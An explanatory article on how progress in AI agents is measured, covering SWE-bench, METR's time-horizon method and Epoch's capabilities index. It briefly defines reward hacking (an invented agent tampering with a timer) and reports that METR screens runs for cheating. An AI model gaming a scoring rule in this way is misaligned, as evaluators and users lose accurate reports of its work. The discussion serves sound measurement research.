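# Criteria for Measuring Progress in AI Agents

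## What AI agents are and how their progress came to be measured

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system. While a chatbot produces text for a person to act on, an agent edits the file or books the flight itself, then uses the result to choose its next action. Companies use agents for programming, customer support, research and operating desktop software, and buyers, funders and regulators have reason to ask how fast agents are improving. Agents can improve by finishing longer jobs, failing less often, needing less help, understanding more of what they are doing or producing more valuable work, but evidence of one kind of improvement is often poor evidence of another.

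### The loop and the harness

People used the word "agent" loosely for years. In the blog post *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a short definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's definition, in an October 2025 press pack, covers any system that can work independently on a user's behalf, which Willison (2025) criticised as vague. Anthropic's definition, in its guide *Building effective agents*, is stricter and requires that the model direct its own steps. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance.

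A good score on programming tasks does not show that a system's underlying model can plan its own work. Agentless, a system for repairing software, always locates the fault, repairs it and then validates the repair. This fixed order makes it a workflow by Anthropic's definition, yet *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, describes Agentless's performance as competitive.

Inside the loop, the model reads the goal and whatever its environment returns, such as a file, an error message or a web page. It issues an action, which software executes, then checks the result before continuing, changing course or stopping. Anthropic considers this feedback at each step crucial for assessing progress, and notes that developers commonly add a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* lists recovery from errors as a characteristic of agents, and the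 loop gives the model a chance to recover.

A model cannot run a command by itself. The *harness*, the software around the model, supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. A minimal harness such as mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a plain command line. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer one, with special commands for searching and editing, a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and a check that rejects any edit containing a syntax error.

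They then held the model fixed and changed what surrounded it. On 300 programming tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% when it had to write its answer in one go from files that a search program had picked. It solved 11% in a loop with a plain command line, and 18% with SWE-agent. Removing only SWE-agent's syntax check lowered its score by three percentage points. Someone who saw only the 11% and 18% scores could easily have credited the difference to a better model. These figures come from 2024, and the gap may well be different for stronger models. But as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together.

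### One task from instruction to score

Yang and colleagues also published the full record of a run on one task from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew these faults from GitHub, where programmers store code and report problems with it. The faulty program in this task was pylint, which checks Python code. Pylint warns about comments that open with a tag such as "TODO", and users can define their own tags through an option called "notes". One user had reported that a tag consisting only of punctuation, "???", produced no warning. The agent received this report, the codebase and a set of instructions.

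The agent began by reproducing the bug. It created a test file with two comments, one tagged "YES" and one tagged "???", ran pylint, and got a warning only for the first. Then it searched the code for the option's name with two dashes in front. The search tool interpreted the dashes as marking one of its own options and returned an error. The agent repeated the same search, then tried plain "notes", which gave 24 matches, nine of them in one file.

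In that file the agent found the pattern that recognises tags. The pattern ended with a marker for a word boundary, a place where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other kind of character. There is no such place between "???" and the colon after it. The agent replaced the marker with a condition that allows any non-word character, or the end of the text, after the tag. It ran pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its test file and submitted the change. The run took thirteen commands.

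The score does not depend on any of these steps. Evaluation software applies the submitted change to the codebase and runs the task's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the maintainers' own repair and passed after it. Other tests, a median of 51 per task, check that older functions still work. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, as they all did here.

The maintainers' pattern accepts only a colon, a space or the end of the text after a tag. Yang and colleagues caution that the agent's broader pattern might have side effects that the tests miss. For example, when the tag is "???", a comment that opens with four question marks triggers a warning under the agent's pattern but not under the maintainers', yet both versions earn the same point.

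### The terms

Disputes over such results turn on a handful of words:

- A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring results. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and its rule is that all the tests must pass.
- The *success rate* is the share of tasks, or of repeated attempts, that satisfy the rule. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%.
- *Validity* is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy and, in Anthropic's view, a better solution for the user than the one the scoring rule expected. (The airline might take a different view.)
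- *Contamination* is the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data. A model that had read the pylint maintainers' repair during training could reproduce it without locating the fault.
- *Saturation* sets in when scores come so near a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates systems. By 2024 the best method solved 94.4% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, as Yang and colleagues noted.
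- *Reward hacking* means obtaining a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. An invented example is an agent that has to make a program faster and tampers with the timer.

Contamination is the hardest of these to rule out from outside. Jimenez and colleagues compared success on faults repaired before 2023 with success on those repaired later, reasoning that a model relying on memory would do worse on the later ones. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones when given the right files. GPT-4, tested on a quarter of the tasks, fell from 1.96% to zero. The researchers found the overall result reassuring, but it is weak evidence because a moderate effect of memory would be hard to see at success rates below 5%. The check also cannot cover later models, which developers trained after the whole benchmark was public.

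### From exam questions to task length

Researchers first measured language models with exams. MMLU, published in 2020, covers subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest meaningful score is around 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

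An exam also requires no action, and the programming exercises of the time required very little, since a few lines of code solved most of them. Jimenez and colleagues wanted problems that were too hard for current models but had solutions a computer could check. They started from about 90,000 proposed changes to twelve popular Python projects and kept those that fixed a reported fault, came with tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The remaining codebases averaged about 3,000 files each. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose the files and the model wrote its change in a single pass, without a loop.

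Seven months later, SWE-agent reached 12.47%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% on the same tasks without the agent loop, so nearly all of that rise came from turning the model into an agent.

The benchmark had faults. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests, vague problem descriptions and programs that were difficult to set up. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released a revised set, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 to address these faults. According to Anthropic, models' scores on the revised set then rose from 40% to over 80% within a year.

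Outside programming, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as done. Researchers had been building multi-step web tasks since 2022, before SWE-bench existed. An agent on such a task can write that it has booked a flight when no booking exists. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks the shop's own records for an order and does not accept a confirmation page as proof. OSWorld extends this approach to a whole operating system, using scripts to inspect files, settings and databases after the agent has finished. In the later customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to deal with whatever this customer says.

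All of these benchmarks report percentages, but percentages from different benchmarks are not on the same scale. Lee points out that everyone knows Humanity's Last Exam, a newer exam, is harder than MMLU, but nobody can easily say how much harder.

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed a different measure. It wanted to explain why models that beat experts on most exam-style questions could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* suggests that agents fail more because they struggle to string many actions together than because they lack the knowledge for any single one. If so, it makes sense to measure progress by *task length*, the time a suitably skilled person needs for the task (however long the agent itself runs). On METR's mostly software-related tasks, task length predicted success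 well. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. METR summarizes such results as a time horizon, the task length at which it estimates that an agent succeeds half the time. It found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin disputes the validity of this measure. He argues that the tasks are contrived because a computer can score every one of them, no other agents take part, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR had itself listed these differences from real work, so the disagreement is about how much they matter. Lee shares part of the worry and expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure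 and the ones people care about.

The new measure was also becoming saturated. The longest tasks in METR's set took people about 30 hours, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has now added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

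### Length, understanding and human involvement

People commonly propose three criteria for progress in AI agents: task length, depth of understanding and human involvement. In practice, depth of understanding has to be judged from behaviour, by whether an agent uses a concept, or a model of a situation, in a way that carries over to new cases. Human involvement covers the work that people still do to specify, supervise, check, correct or redo an agent's task. An agent that improves on one criterion may not improve on the others.

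The pylint run already gives some reason to doubt the agent's understanding. Before making its repair, the agent wrote that the word-boundary marker fails when punctuation follows a tag. But in its own test file, a colon followed "YES", and pylint still reported that tag. The agent then correctly noted that "???" is all punctuation, so its explanation was perhaps half right. It finished the task anyway, but its partial understanding would show on new cases such as the comment with four question marks.

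METR's update shows a similar split at a much longer time horizon. Newsroom America reports that performance on tasks with automatic checks continued to rise exponentially. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, but its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The long time horizon did not predict these failures, though they are imperfect evidence about understanding because a model may not know what METR's staff need.

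Human involvement depends on the employer as well as on the agent. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that companies will not hand over control to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solely because it completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours in METR's tests. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but a hypothetical example shows how employers can differ. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes a four-hour job at each of two firms. One firm requires an employee to approve each of the agent's 60 commands, at two minutes apiece, which takes two hours. The other lets the agent run and has an employee read the finished work for 20 minutes. The first firm uses six times as much human time, even though the agent's time horizon is the same.

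## Choosing a measure that fits the claim

Either of those firms could truthfully announce that agents "can now do half a day's work". But nobody could test that claim without knowing which system did the work, what kind of tasks it did, how often it succeeded, how much human help it had, what it cost, and what it was compared with. Specifying these details usually splits the claim into several, some of which may be false.

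### From a slogan to a testable claim

"Agent" can mean a model, a model in a particular harness, or a product for sale. These can perform very differently, as SWE-agent's effect on GPT-4 Turbo's score showed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adds that scores often depend heavily on the prompt and on how much compute evaluators allow, and that these settings often differ from those of the products people use. A tester should therefore report the model, the harness and the compute limit together.

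A task length of "half a day" is ambiguous too, because a bug that takes a newcomer four hours may take the program's maintainer one. Anyone making the claim also has to state the kind of task and how the tester chose the sample, because tasks chosen for being easy to score are weak evidence about the rest of a job.

The required success rate matters at least as much. The invented agent with the four-hour time horizon, called the *example agent* from here on, has even odds of success on four-hour tasks, and its odds halve each time the task length doubles. This is a simple case of the kind of curve METR fits to its results.

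| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (invented) | 94% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The example agent can do half a day's work if half of its attempts may fail, but only an hour's work if four in five must succeed.

Help and cost can move these figures a lot. An employee who corrects the agent halfway through will probably raise its success rate, and so will a budget that pays for three attempts. The comparison could be with an unaided employee, with an employee who uses last year's agent, or with ordinary software. A testable version of the slogan might read as follows (the details are invented):

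> On a random sample of maintenance tasks from one firm's backlog, this model in this harness produces a change that reviewers accept on at least half of its first attempts, compared with 90% for the firm's own engineers. Each task takes those engineers three to five hours. The model gets no help after the initial instruction and costs less than $40 a task.

This claim is much narrower than the slogan, and a bad result could refute it. Chojecki (2025) formalizes much the same list in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. A test has to fix its tasks, its scoring rule, the quality that counts as success, how it samples, and how it counts resources such as computing time and operators' time. Chojecki also wants the resource rules to stay the same across the systems being compared, since otherwise an agent could seem better only because it had more resources.

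### Five claims and the evidence they need

People who repeat the slogan may mean any of five things. One is *best-case capability*, the claim that an agent can do a task at all under favourable conditions. A single genuine success can be enough to show this, so the tester may allow many attempts, a generous budget and the best available harness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmarks, reports that when Phuong and colleagues repeated their trials, they found that the highest scores came from outputs the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks, but a user who tried one once should have expected a failure.

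A claim of *dependable use* requires measuring the success rate on ordinary first attempts in the setup the user will have, as well as the consequences of the failures. A firm that can tolerate one failure in 20 should give the example agent only tasks of up to about 13 minutes, even though the agent's time horizon is four hours.

A claim about *replacement of labour* requires counting human hours with and without the agent. Suppose an employee spends 30 minutes checking each of the example agent's four-hour tasks and redoes the failed ones from scratch. Human time then averages two and a half hours per task, a saving of about 38%. This saving cannot be calculated from the time horizon or the success rate alone. High benchmark scores are not enough to show that an agent can replace labour either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's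 work in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of model capabilities.

A claim about *speed of progress* needs measurements at several dates, with the same tasks, harness and budget, or with the effect of any changes to them separated out. It also needs a scale on which equal steps stand for equal improvements, which is hard to get.

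*Hazard* is the claim that an agent could do serious damage, either on its own or when used by someone who means harm. Even rare successes matter for this claim. The example agent fails 80% of 16-hour tasks, which is too unreliable for most employers. But if a cyberattack is as hard for it as other 16-hour tasks, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Rare events also matter for accidental harm, so measuring it requires large samples. An agent that takes no harmful action in 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%.

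One score cannot support all five claims because they require incompatible test conditions. A tester looking for hazards should give the agent every advantage, since underestimating it is the dangerous error, but a buyer should give it only the advantages that the firm's own staff will have. A claim about labour depends on human hours, which neither test needs to record.

### Properties of a good criterion

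A good criterion for any claim is clearly defined, cannot be satisfied trivially, relates directly to the question, and leaves room for higher scores. Benchmarks often lack at least one of these qualities. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences for new language-model benchmarks and ended up with 445. Twenty-nine experts then assessed these for *construct validity*, which is how well a score serves as evidence about an abstract ability such as reasoning.

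Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Abilities with many parts are a particular problem. For example, one benchmark of "agentic capabilities" covers both recognising what the user wants and producing output in a required format. An agent that fails only at formatting could get the same low score as one that misunderstands the request, so Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately.

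It is easy to overlook trivial ways of satisfying a criterion when writing it. For example, a program that corrects spelling mistakes in documentation satisfies "contributes to open-source software without supervision." Milestones about the *first* time an AI system does something are especially weak, since one fluke or one generous judge is enough. Requiring a certain success rate on a random sample of tasks prevents most of these problems. If the sample comes from a live backlog, though, the remaining tasks get harder once agents have cleared the easy ones, so agents may improve without their success rate rising.

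Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, researchers took tasks only from datasets that were easy to obtain, and for another 27.0% they took some of the tasks from such datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because the exam forbids calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, which is hard for language models.

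Researchers can test this relation statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard checks. Scores on benchmarks meant to measure mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). In the review, only 53.4% of benchmark papers offered any evidence of validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind.

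Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a serious gap because scores vary considerably by chance. On 100 four-hour tasks, the example agent would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of test runs, so another agent's score of 56% would be weak evidence that it was better.

The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only academic conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

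Benchmarks lose room for higher scores faster than any other property, and to measure long-run trends they also need questions that early models can answer. Ho and colleagues point out that the earliest GPT models would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither benchmark can therefore track progress over the whole period from the earliest GPT models to o3.

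### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A *composite index* avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues that describes the method, and employs two of the paper's five authors, but Epoch describes the index as its own independent product.

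The method estimates one ability $C_m$ for each model, and a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them in a formula from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

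| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. If models that took two benchmarks did well on one and badly on the other, the fit assigns the second a higher difficulty. It can then place a model that took only the easier benchmark on the same scale as a model that took only the harder one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Scores near 0% or 100% hardly help to estimate a model's ability, so Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

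The scores do not determine a zero or a unit for the scale, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-4 then comes out at about 126, so GPT-5's number is 19% higher. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 had 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, which is 66% higher. Neither percentage is meaningful, and only gaps between models can be informative.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That is seven-tenths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A 14-point gain would take a model from 50% to 95% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, but only to 75% on one with WeirdML's.

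The rate depends on the dates chosen. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it is between 16 and 17 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it is just under 15. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than one point apart, and Epoch's 90% interval for each is about six points wide, so the index cannot reliably rank them.

A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Someone choosing a programming agent would do better with Epoch's separate index for software engineering. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the overall score without adding any information.

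Chojecki proposes a different kind of composite, which multiplies weighted scores on ten abilities, so a zero on any of them gives a zero overall. This penalises agents with uneven abilities, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the paper illustrates the scale only with synthetic experiments.

### Ranking and quantity

Benchmark scores can rank systems without showing how much better one is than another. The even spacing of the ECI comes largely from its formula, which assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness. Replacing each model's ability with its exponential, and adjusting the formula to match, would leave every predicted score and ranking unchanged but turn the steady gain of 14 points a year into exponential growth. The benchmark scores give no reason to prefer either version.

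Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that, when the ECI was new, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. If the example agent had two predecessors, with horizons of one hour and two hours, the two improvements would be equal in points, but the later one would be twice as large in hours. One company could therefore report steady progress and another accelerating progress from the same three agents.

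Epoch AI concedes that absolute ECI scores are meaningless and that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to ECI points. But it maintains that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, and that a change in the trend's slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

The best evidence for Epoch's position is that its index predicts other results. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to fit a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, against a median of 0.62 for the single benchmarks with enough data, so the index is a better summary than most of its parts. But this does not answer the objection about spacing, because a good fit to the logarithm of hours cannot show whether hours, their logarithm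 or something else is the right measure of ability.

A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because any smooth change of scale stretches the trend just before and just after the bend by the same factor and leaves the ratio of the two slopes unchanged. Epoch AI reports such a bend in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. It looked for acceleration on four measures in all, including an index built only from mathematics problems.

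But the bend could come from the tests. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which are also strengths of the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. If many new tests of this kind entered the index at about the same time, the scale may bend there, and other measures that lean the same way would not independently confirm an acceleration. The method Ho and colleagues used to detect accelerations also gives false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. An acceleration in 2024 is plausible on this evidence, but its size is uncertain.

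For some purposes the spacing between scores does not matter, because release dates can be used to measure the gap between models in months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 149, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The ranking and these dates are enough to conclude that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, or between five and ten months given the uncertainty in V4-Pro's score.

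## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

A gap of eight months is easier to interpret than a gap of ten index points because months are a familiar unit. METR's time horizon is appealing for the same reason, since it is measured in hours of human work. But people often mistake these hours for something else, such as the time the agent spends working or its user spends waiting.

### Human time, running time and calendar time

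*Human time*, or task length, is the only one of these durations used to calculate the time horizon. *Running time* is how long the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR does not report exact running times because they vary a lot with the company hosting the model and the agent's setup.

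*Calendar time* is all the time between the request and the usable result, including queues, crashes, nights and reviews. It can be much longer than running time. The roughly 1,000 runs in a METR evaluation should in theory take about a day, but the evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious runs.

Suppose the example agent starts a task that would take a person four hours at 5.20 p.m. and finishes at 6 p.m., and an employee approves the result at nine the next morning. The human time is four hours, the running time is 40 minutes and the calendar time is 15 hours and 40 minutes. A developer that advertises "hours of autonomous work" may be quoting running time, which a slow agent can accumulate without achieving much.

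METR also does not add up human time across separate jobs. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what came before.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard to cover every model from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three collections. The first has 66 small steps from software work, each of which takes a person between one and 30 seconds. The second, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, has tasks in software engineering,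 machine learning and cybersecurity.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest tasks. The agent must write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any payment twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and the average human time in METR's data is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

To get such times, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that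 a task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

To test an agent, METR first chooses a harness using a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking and rescore runs where necessary. This step can decide the result. According to METR (2026), the measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was treated.

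METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with slope $b$. The agent's ability is the logarithm of its horizon, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the human time. The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings between the horizon and the task's length, and each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by $e^b$. METR finds the values of $h$ and $b$ that best match the recorded results, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks so that no single theme dominates the fit.

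The example agent's odds have so far halved exactly with each doubling, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.69 and an 80% time horizon of one hour. Suppose that further tests leave its 50% horizon at four hours but give a slope of 0.6. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, so the task has to satisfy

$$0.6\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The task must therefore be 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours. Dividing 240 minutes by $2^{2.31}$, or about 5, gives an 80% time horizon of about 48 minutes. The agent's 80% horizon has fallen by a fifth, although its headline figure is the same.

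Real agents can have flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. The Decoder notes that older models have a similar 80% horizon and concludes that Opus 4.5 is mainly better at longer tasks.

Part of that pattern could come from the formula. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent starts to succeed on more of the long tasks it usually fails, the whole curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not got worse at anything. METR says a more flexible curve would be better, but it kept the simple one partly because it was easy to understand and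 because METR had added the 80% figure mainly as a check.

Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. The example agent's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 71 seconds. To confirm this, METR would need very many tasks about a minute long, and a few broken tasks among them could easily outnumber the agent's real failures. For these reasons, METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, although it expects them to follow a similar trend.

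An agent may succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. All of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Repeating a task therefore gives much less information than adding a new one.

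Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. If the example agent's two predecessors had horizons of one hour and two hours, and the three were released at six-month intervals, the doubling time would be six months. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the method.

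### Results from 2025 to November 2026

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, and the best model in the March 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. Models improved so quickly that the suite soon had too few hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks that determined the original results took people eight hours or less.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the definition or human time of another 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different software for running the tests, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Five of them show the effect (the ranges are 95% intervals):

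| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 121 min (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) |

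METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly redrawing tasks, task families and runs at random from its data and refitting the curve. The intervals show how much the horizon might change with a new set of tasks of the same kind. The added long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably, but its upper end is still more than twice the estimate. Because all the models attempt largely the same tasks, an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

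The revision also changed the estimated speed of progress. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 54-fold on the original suite and 91-fold on the new one. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. This is mainly because older models' horizons went down and newer ones' went up, though the two sets of models also differ a little. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and regards the new suite as better overall. Still, the doubling time fell by about a fifth without any model having changed, and anyone who joins results from two suites into one line could easily mistake such a shift for an acceleration in AI.

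Changing the software made less difference. When METR ran the original tasks on both systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old system to 164 on the new one, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Most of this was probably noise, though GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old system.

New models soon became too capable for this suite too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee explains that METR can set both lower and upper bounds on a model's ability only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. Without them, METR can tell that the horizon is long but can hardly limit how long it might be.

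Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR corrected a mistake in *regularization*, a technique that keeps a fit from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less (METR, 2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

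METR responded to this ceiling with a set of much longer tasks, in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025.

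A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2024. This may not mean that progress has slowed, since a change in the tasks or the range of models could easily produce a difference of that size. The estimate of "about a work week" is also rough, and it describes tasks with automatic checks, not METR's judgement tasks. Newsroom America reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that people often misread the original plot because its measures are complex.

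### What reanalyses of the data found

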